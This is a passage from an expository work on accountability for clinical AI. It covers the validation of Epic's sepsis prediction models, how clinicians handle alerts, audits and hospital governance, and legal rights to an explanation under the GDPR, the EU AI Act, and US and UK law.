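| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
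| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis as well | 0.47 | 20% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, so it could raise a score because a doctor had already acted. As with the pneumonia network, the records reflected doctors' decisions as well as patients' illnesses. Part of the drop in performance may instead be due to the model having less information early in a stay.

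Kamran and colleagues needed only the scores and the times of the orders to test Epic's model. It was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, but Epic kept it proprietary. Testing from outside showed when the model failed and suggested why. It couldn't show how much weight the model gave to antibiotics or what would happen if Epic removed them from the model.

Smaller hospitals can learn less from this kind of test. If a hospital has $n$ patients with sepsis and the alert catches a share $p$ of them, the margin of error is roughly

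$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

With 70 cases and a measured sensitivity of 33%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%, which is enough to reject a claim of 80%. But if only ten of the 70 were cancer patients, the range would widen to 4% to 62%.

### The model that replaced it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old one at every site.

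Most of the new model's alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. At one site, the new model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by more than fifty to one, so only a fifth of flagged patients had sepsis.

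The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The test also left out some patients, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis, so an alert that caught 60% of the rest would have given advance warning for only about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

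The measured accuracy of alerts depends on whether they are counted by patient or individually. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of patients flagged by the new version of the model went on to develop sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were right. A doctor deciding whether to interrupt her work for an alert needs the second figure.

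This evidence doesn't show whether the new model saves lives, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure, but it gives hospitals a good reason to replace the old one. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, and their boards could reasonably ask why they had not switched.

### When the alert goes off

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish three ways to handle a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system: deferring to the system, overruling it, and asking for a second human opinion. Deferring to every alert from the old sepsis model would have meant treating about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Overruling every alert would have been right 87% of the time, but would have made the alerts pointless. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse examine the patient or that the team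 discuss her case before anyone starts treatment.

The clinician owes the patient an account of what she does after an alert, and a short record of the score, the time, her decision and her reason makes this possible. The hospital can use the same records to question the owner of the alert. If nurses on a surgical ward override most alerts because patients often have a raised temperature after an operation, the threshold is probably wrong for that ward. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye surgery, lists override patterns among the things a hospital should monitor.

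Recording why a clinician followed an alert is also useful, because acting on an alert can make it look correct. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the records will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the number of sepsis cases did not rise noticeably after the new model was introduced. If doctors note when they are acting only on an alert, an auditor can examine those cases separately.

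Override records can't show why the model gave a high score, and clinicians in a hurry may enter whichever reason is quickest to select. Explaining 181 alerts at one minute each would take about three hours. A hospital might get better answers by asking for reasons in only a random tenth of cases.

### What a patient can find out and dispute

The Joint Commission's guidance is cautious about telling patients. Hospitals should notify them "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, defend a firmer rule. Whenever a clinician has used advice from an AI system, the patient should hear about it. They expect most patients to be satisfied with the doctor's explanation, but those who want to contest the diagnosis should be able to get 13 kinds of information under four headings:

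| What the patient can contest | What she is entitled to know | A possible challenge to a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which types of personal data the system used, and where they came from | The blood count belongs to another patient |
| Bias | What data trained the system, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it has had | The developer labelled cases from billing codes, which may be less reliable for some groups |
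| Performance | How well the system performs, how anyone knows, the key indicators behind the result, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision | Her fast pulse has another cause |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible | Nobody examined her before starting antibiotics |

These headings safeguard patients' rights to privacy, to freedom from discrimination, and to protect themselves from harm, including harm from a badly organised process, such as one in which the doctor merely approves what the system proposes. Ploug and Holm think a patient with initial grounds for suspecting bias can also demand an investigation of her own result, for instance by having the system run again with some of her details changed.

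Ploug and Holm argue that these demands don't reduce accuracy, because they apply to neural networks as easily as to simple models. This is true of most of the demands. A hospital can look up where the data came from, how the system did in tests and who is responsible, provided the developer has documented the training. Ploug and Holm also ask for the key indicators so that a patient can challenge the substance of a diagnosis, which partly answers Buijsman's complaint that the patient couldn't contest the reasoning. But these are harder to provide for an opaque system, because the hospital needs an explanation method to identify them, and such methods often contradict each other.

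A duty to inform is also hard to apply to a sepsis score, because the program recalculates it every 15 minutes for every patient and few patients would want to hear about each result. A sensible hospital would tell patients about the program at admission and again if an alert led to treatment. Holm (2024) adds rights to a second opinion and to care without AI. A patient who chose care without AI would lose any warning the alert might have given, so staff would have to watch her more closely.

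Patients whom the program misses are in a worse position, because they have no alert to contest and may never learn that the program scored them. Usually nobody looks up the score until someone has been harmed.

### After a missed case

Suppose a woman dies of sepsis two days after an operation and the program never flagged her. The hospital owes her family an account. The log can show that her score peaked at five, one point below the threshold, and that her blood count arrived three hours late, but not whether the delay kept her score down. To find out, someone would have to run the model again with the result entered on time, and perhaps only the developer can do that.

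The Joint Commission and its partner advise hospitals to treat such a case like any other threat to patient safety. Staff enter it in the hospital's incident system, and the hospital informs its leaders and the developer. It can also send the details, without names, to an independent organisation that collects confidential reports from many hospitals. This outside reporting is voluntary and doesn't identify the hospital, which may make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes. Combining the reports may also show that a fault one hospital would put down to bad luck is part of a pattern. But the organisation can't question a hospital it can't identify or impose consequences on it, so the scheme helps hospitals learn without making them accountable in Bovens's sense.

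Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported that there were too many. The reports led to a quick response, but they couldn't establish whether the model was scoring patients with a new disease incorrectly or the patients really were that ill. Nurses can easily notice too many alerts, but they would have had little to report if the model had issued too few.

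An audit looks for failures that nobody has reported. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for one. Before any testing, the auditor considers how the system could fail at its clinical task, what might contribute to each failure, and what would happen to patients. For the sepsis alert, contributing factors could include a late blood count, a badly chosen threshold, or a message that reaches a nurse who has gone off duty.

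*The medical algorithmic audit* then recommends three kinds of test:

- In exploratory error analysis, the auditor reads through the system's mistakes to see what they have in common. She might find that many of the missed patients had recently had surgery.
- In subgroup testing, she compares error rates between groups chosen in advance. Cancer patients would be an obvious choice here, since the first Epic model did worse in hospitals that treated more of them, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.
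- In adversarial testing, she tries to make the system fail, for example by deleting a test result from a copy of a record and checking whether the score changes sensibly.

The last step is to reduce the harm from whatever the auditor finds. Liu told the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that staff can use the results to make a system safer or to withdraw it. The procedure makes the developer and the hospital jointly responsible for auditing, because the developer knows how the model was built and the hospital knows what happened to the patients.

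Lauren Oakden-Rayner audited a system that detects hip fractures before any hospital used it. According to *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the audit found that the system failed repeatedly in several conditions and was less sensitive than expected at the threshold the developers had chosen in advance. A hospital could act on both findings without knowing how the system worked internally.

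An audit can't prove that every fault has been found. Subgroup testing covers only the groups someone thought to test. Exploratory analysis covers only the mistakes that show up in the records, and the pneumonia network's fault would not have shown up there.

### How many hospitals do this

The best figures come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, to which about half of the hospitals replied. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records software. Those hospitals answered as follows:

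| Practice | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitored after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report testing said they didn't know whether it had been done, although the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alert for bias, a patient is unlikely to find out.

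These percentages probably make hospitals look more careful than they are, because hospitals reported them themselves and could count a quick look at last month's alerts as a test, as well as something like the Michigan study. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same survey for a slightly broader group of hospitals that used predictive models. A third of them did none of the three things for most of their models, and fewer than half did all three.

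The hospitals surveyed also reported who was accountable for evaluating the models. Three quarters named more than one person or group, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. The comparison is fair if each group has its own task, but if groups share a task, each may assume that another has done it, which is known as the problem of many hands.

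A 2026 survey of 120 US health systems found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The scheme certifies hospitals, not individual products, so a certificate would indicate that a hospital has a procedure for checking its sepsis alert, but not that the alert works well.

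### Notes and advice from language models

Hospitals also use language models to draft notes from a recorded consultation, reply to patients' messages and suggest billing codes. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their records software in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. More than a quarter of the hospitals that did not regularly test their predictive models were already using a language model.

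Local testing is harder for AI-drafted notes because a note isn't simply right or wrong. A hospital can compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count what the model left out, got wrong or made up. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that AI drafts frequently introduced errors and irrelevant details.

The clinician who signs the note is responsible for it. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error, such as a missing allergy. She has to read 99 sound drafts attentively for each one she needs to correct, and staying attentive gets harder as the drafts become more reliable. Patients can help catch errors in a note more than they can in a risk score. A woman who told her doctor about an allergy needs no medical training to see that the note omits it. Hospitals could therefore show patients their notes promptly and give them an easy way to request a correction.

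When a doctor asks a language model for advice, the hospital should keep the question, the answer and the model version, because the same question may produce a different answer a month later. These records can show what the doctor read before deciding, but not why the model gave that answer, even if the answer included reasons, because those may be incomplete.

### Whether clinicians take the blame

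All these procedures leave a clinician's name on the final decision. Critics can object that hospitals are making her responsible for a system she can't check. If she overrides an alert and the patient turns out to have had sepsis, the record of her override will look like negligence. The developer's choice of billing codes and the committee's choice of threshold are much less visible.

The numbers support this objection. If examining a patient after an alert takes ten minutes, staff using the old sepsis model would spend about 30 hours on the 181 alerts among 1,000 patients. Fewer than five of those patients would have sepsis that doctors had not already treated in time, which comes to more than six hours of work per such patient. A nurse who examines patients less carefully after 50 false alarms is reacting as most people would. The hospital could have predicted this from the false alarm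 rate, which she had no way to change.

It would be fairer to hold each party accountable for what it could have found out. The developer knew that the model used antibiotics as an input. The hospital could have measured how often its alerts were right. The nurse could see that her patient was confused and breathing fast. If she ignored those signs, she should have to explain why, whether or not there was an alert. If the patient had shown no such signs and the nurse had dismissed an alert of a type that is wrong seven times out of eight, the hospital should look first at the alert. It should also judge her by all her decisions about alerts, since even a nurse who has good reason to dismiss each of a hundred alerts will be wrong about a few.

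This division works only if the hospital could have found out. Large hospital groups can employ people to test models, but independent hospitals often can't, and Chang and colleagues found them less likely to test for accuracy and bias. Four in five hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their records software, and a small hospital can hardly threaten to replace that company. It could pool its results with similar hospitals, or require the developer by contract to test the alert on the hospital's patients and report the results. If it can do neither, it should tell its nurses that nobody has checked the alert on their patients, and it shouldn't discipline them for distrusting the alert.

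## The legal right to an explanation

Most of the steps a hospital can take to account for its AI are voluntary. If an organisation doesn't want to explain a decision, the person affected needs a legal right to make it explain. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the newer AI Act create this right for some decisions. In the leading case, a woman in Austria spent years trying to find out why she couldn't have a phone contract.

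### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions by a controller that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data.

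Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller to tell her, if she asks, whether it has made such a decision about her and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the expected consequences. The controller normally has a month to reply, and the reply is usually free. Other articles require it to provide similar information without being asked, around the time it obtains her data.

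After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, scholars disputed whether these articles created a right to have an individual decision explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many also doubted such a right would achieve much, since the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

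An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The employee needs the training and authority to decide differently, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government. But on a widely held view, Article 22 no longer applies once someone has properly examined the case, even if she trusted the system too much. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the radiologist signs the program's reports without reading them, but probably not if the radiologist studies the scan and then defers to the program. Yet the experiments on overreliance suggest that the program may have determined the result in both cases.

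A credit agency could avoid responsibility in another way, by saying that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, so the agency has to answer for the score in those cases.

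The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning could extend to medicine. If doctors sent home nearly every patient who got a low score from the pneumonia network, a court might treat the score as the decision.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a woman whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she couldn't afford it.

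CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In October 2019 a federal court found that this didn't tell her enough to understand how the company had arrived at the score. It ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by neither providing the information nor justifying its refusal.

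That judgment was final, but it didn't get CK an explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment. She then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

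- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers.

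The Vienna court wanted a check because it suspected that Dun & Bradstreet had described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The information CK had received, including the score, indicated that her credit was very good, yet the assessment that reached the phone company had apparently classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022, the court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled her to know.

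### What the company had to explain

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The judges based this on the right to contest a decision. A person can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the information has to be good enough for that purpose. The ruling settled the old dispute in favour of the right and binds courts throughout the EU.

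A controller has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and easily understood form, so that the person can tell which of her data it used. It has to do this even if the calculation is complex. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

An invented example shows why a formula may be useless even when it is simple. Suppose the company gives CK's age, address and sex values from 0 to 100 and takes the average:

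$\text{score} = \dfrac{a + d + g}{3}$

CK's age earns 90, her address 20 and her sex 70. Her score is the average, 60, and the phone company requires 65. CK could read this formula without any training. It would confirm that the three factors were weighted equally, but she still wouldn't know that her address had brought her score below 65.

She would learn this if the company told her that an address worth 35 would have raised her score to 65. Similarly, the Court of Justice wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can also produce for a neural network.

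Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so the company could choose a convenient one. If it told CK only that she would have passed had her sex earned 85 points, she might never find out about the address. It is also doubtful whether a single counterfactual can describe the "principles" of a large network, since it gives only one point at which the result would change.

The words "actually applied" matter most for CK, because they require the explanation to be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. She could also demand the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had given the phone company and check whether its data were correct. A simplified account that fits the result but misdescribes the calculation, like the approximations that Babic and Cohen criticise, would be hard to defend under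 this standard.

### Who may see the trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a country can't decide the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A controller that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much of it the person may see. Protecting secrets should not result in the person learning nothing.

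The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The expert's list of scores would have contained such data, so the company would have to show the list to an authority or court. The authority or court could then check the explanation against the list without necessarily passing the list on to CK. This is a sensible compromise, though she may have to trust someone else's finding that the explanation is true.

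### How the ruling serves explicability

The ruling does a lot for intelligibility by requiring explanations that lay people, the audience most explanation tools serve worst, can understand, and by not letting developers use opacity as an excuse. But the explanation covers only the process that produced the score. In the example, CK could learn why she scored 60 and still not know why a contract for €10 a month required 65. The phone company set that threshold, and it wasn't a party to the case.

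The result is more mixed for accountability. The ruling identifies an actor, the controller, and forums that can inspect the controller's secrets and order it to answer. With an explanation, CK could demand corrections or claim compensation under other articles of the GDPR. But Bovens's definition also requires the actor to justify its conduct, and a company can explain clearly that it marked a woman down for her address without showing that this was reasonable. She would need another rule, perhaps from discrimination law, to argue that it was unreasonable.

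Enforcement was the weakest part. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won a final judgment and, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), still left the national court to decide the dispute. Few people would litigate for so long over a contract worth €120 a year. Other customers benefit from CK's persistence, but a company that expects most of them to give up has little reason to explain itself well the first time.

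### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act began as a product safety law, and there was much debate over whether it should also give individuals rights. The European Parliament added the right to an explanation late in the negotiations. Wendehorst had earlier recommended individual rights in a report for the Austrian government. She and Dorffner describe the right to an explanation as, strictly speaking, the only right in the Act that belongs to the people affected.

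Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, the deployer of an AI system must explain the decision, so a patient would ask the hospital and a borrower would ask the bank. This right applies when a decision about a person is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but the article sets no deadline for doing so.

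This comes close to Buijsman's proposal that people should explain the decision rather than the system. A hospital could say that the program ranked the patient as non-urgent, that a nurse confirmed the ranking after taking her pulse and temperature, and that both readings were normal. It might not have to say how the program produced the ranking. If the nurse had accepted the ranking without checking it, though, the ranking would be the main element of the decision, and the hospital would have little else to offer as an explanation.

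Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a human is involved. A recital refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner would go further and include any use that could by its nature substantially influence the result. On their reading, the patient whose radiologist studied the scan but deferred to the program would no longer fail just because the radiologist was involved, though she would still fail for another reason.

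### Which medical systems are covered

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and police work, and it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, which lists product safety laws, including those on medical devices. A program that reads chest scans for cancer can therefore be high-risk without patients having a right to an explanation under Article 86.

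Annex III does include some medical uses:

| Use of AI | Covered by Article 86? |
|---|---|
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
| Deciding for a public authority who is entitled to public healthcare | Yes |
| Assessing risks and setting prices for health insurance | Yes |
| Reading a scan for signs of cancer | Usually not |
| Alerting staff on a ward to possible sepsis | Usually not |

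*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, recognises that a system can fall under both annexes. If a developer sold the pneumonia network to emergency departments for deciding who needed a bed most urgently, the network could be both a medical device and a triage system, and the asthmatic patient sent home on the basis of its output could ask for an explanation. If the developer sold it only as a diagnostic aid, she probably couldn't. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which Kowalski (2026) summarises in *AI Act*, whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement.

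It's hard to see why a patient should care about this distinction, since a missed tumour can harm her as much as being put in the wrong place in the queue. It makes more sense as a division between laws, because product safety rules are about whether a device works and Annex III is mostly about power over people. But a diagnosis often determines what treatment a patient gets, so for her it is a decision too.

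The Act also lets developers take some systems out of the high-risk category if they judge that the systems don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 doesn't apply to these systems, but that a deployer can't avoid the article by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for minor tasks.

Simple software may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. This excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Annex III covers AI that authorities use to reclaim benefits, but a scheme like Robodebt, which divided a yearly income by 26, would probably not count as AI. The GDPR would still apply, because Article 22 covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

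### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, and on paper people have had the right since then.

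In practice, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may not help many people before 2028. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its "operators" only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definition of an operator includes deployers. Read literally, this exempts a hospital from Article 86 for any triage system it uses today. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

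A patient could answer that, on this reading, the right would apply to almost nothing for 16 months, although legislators chose not to postpone it. She could add that the reasons given in the amending regulation are mainly about letting developers keep selling an unchanged product without new certification, and that explaining a decision to her requires no change to the product. A hospital's lawyers could reply that the text uses the word "operators", and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet either. A court will have to choose between the patient's argument, which better fits the purpose of Article 86, and the hospital's, which better fits the wording of Article 111(2).

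She may also not know that there is anything to ask about, because Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system, is among the postponed rules.

### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

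The lender can state its reasons very briefly. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But it must name the factors that actually lowered her score, even if their connection with repaying a loan is obscure.

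The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system, which can rank them differently. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for those who only just passed. Compared with the average applicant, the woman refused under the bank's rule lost 4 points on income and 3 on debt, so income comes first. But if those who only just passed have an average income of 42 and average debts of 11, compared with her 40 and 15, she loses 0.8 points on income and 2.4 on debt, so debt comes first. A lender that uses only two facts can list both, but one that uses 50 has to leave most of them out, so its choice of method affects which reasons the applicant is given.

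Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would have helped someone in CK's position more directly. A company that turns down a customer because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, disclose any credit score it used and list the main factors that lowered the score. The customer can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. CK would have received less of an explanation than the Court of Justice later required, but at once and without a lawsuit. Neither law gives a patient the right to an explanation of a diagnosis.

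EU law on loans has moved closer to American law. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a human review. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's to make the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation must contain, though not everyone accepts this. Article 86 adds little here, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

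### Looser rules in the UK, and perhaps in the EU

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that let organisations make most significant decisions automatically without needing consent, a contract or a law that authorises them. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The change affects borrowers more than patients, because the stricter rules still apply to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

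The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This definition should cover the radiologist who signs reports without reading them. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling when they decide what information a person is entitled to, but they don't have to follow it.

| Law | Who must answer | Which decisions | What the person can demand |
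|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller, including a credit agency whose score is decisive | Significant and solely automated | The procedure and principles actually applied, and usually human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Significant and based on most Annex III systems | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | Credit refusals, automated or not | The specific main reasons |
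| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The controller | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and human review |

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. Its draft of November 2025 would turn the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The draft would also let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. This could weaken the right to an explanation more than the new Article 22 would, because the right that CK won is part of the right of access. A company might argue that a customer like her made the request to get a phone contract rather than to protect her data.

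None of this was law by late October 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council still had to negotiate a final text. Until those talks produce a new law, Article 22 and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling stand as they are.

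## What regulators and courts can demand

CK spent years trying to get one company to explain one score. A regulator can question a developer about every score its product has produced, and a court can make the developer pay for harm. Some of these powers depend on somebody understanding the model, but most need only records and results:

| Power | What the authority mainly needs | Must anyone understand the model? |
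|---|---|---|
| Require information before sale | Documents and test results | Only under a few rules |
| Inspect a system in use | Logs, incident reports, error rates | Rarely |
| Order changes or withdrawal | Evidence of a risk | Not to withdraw it, but often to repair it |
| Fine | Proof that someone broke a duty | Usually not |
| Make someone pay for harm | Evidence of a fault, of harm and of a link between them | Sometimes |

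### Information before sale

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must meet most of its obligations before selling the system. It must write instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The developer must also build the system to log events automatically, and design it so that the person overseeing it can interpret or override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

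A developer can do nearly all of this for an opaque system. The developer can report how often a chest scan program misses tumours in women over 70 without knowing why it misses them. The Act's closest requirement to intelligibility is that a system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. But the instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

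These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, the duties were delayed because the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that are supposed to supervise and certify the systems. In the meantime, European medical device law still requires an independent body to assess most new diagnostic software.

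The amendment may also narrow the duties for medical AI. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the European Commission can limit the developer's duties on logs, instructions and human oversight where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will do so. It cannot limit the main duties of deployers.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies general device regulations from 2002 to medical AI. These let developers of the lowest-risk devices, including some software, certify their own products. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to recommend, during 2026, a new framework for AI in healthcare.

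### Advice that a doctor can check

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
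- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition rewards intelligibility. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, it calls for a plain-language account of the software's methods, data, validation and limits, as well as the relevant facts about the patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition because a doctor needs time to read this information, but that the agency hasn't made clear which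 decisions are time-critical.

Under the guidance, which isn't binding, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can, for example, fall outside the device rules. The FDA still regulates the same software as a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. By that logic, a sepsis alert looks like a device too. The FDA has also become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

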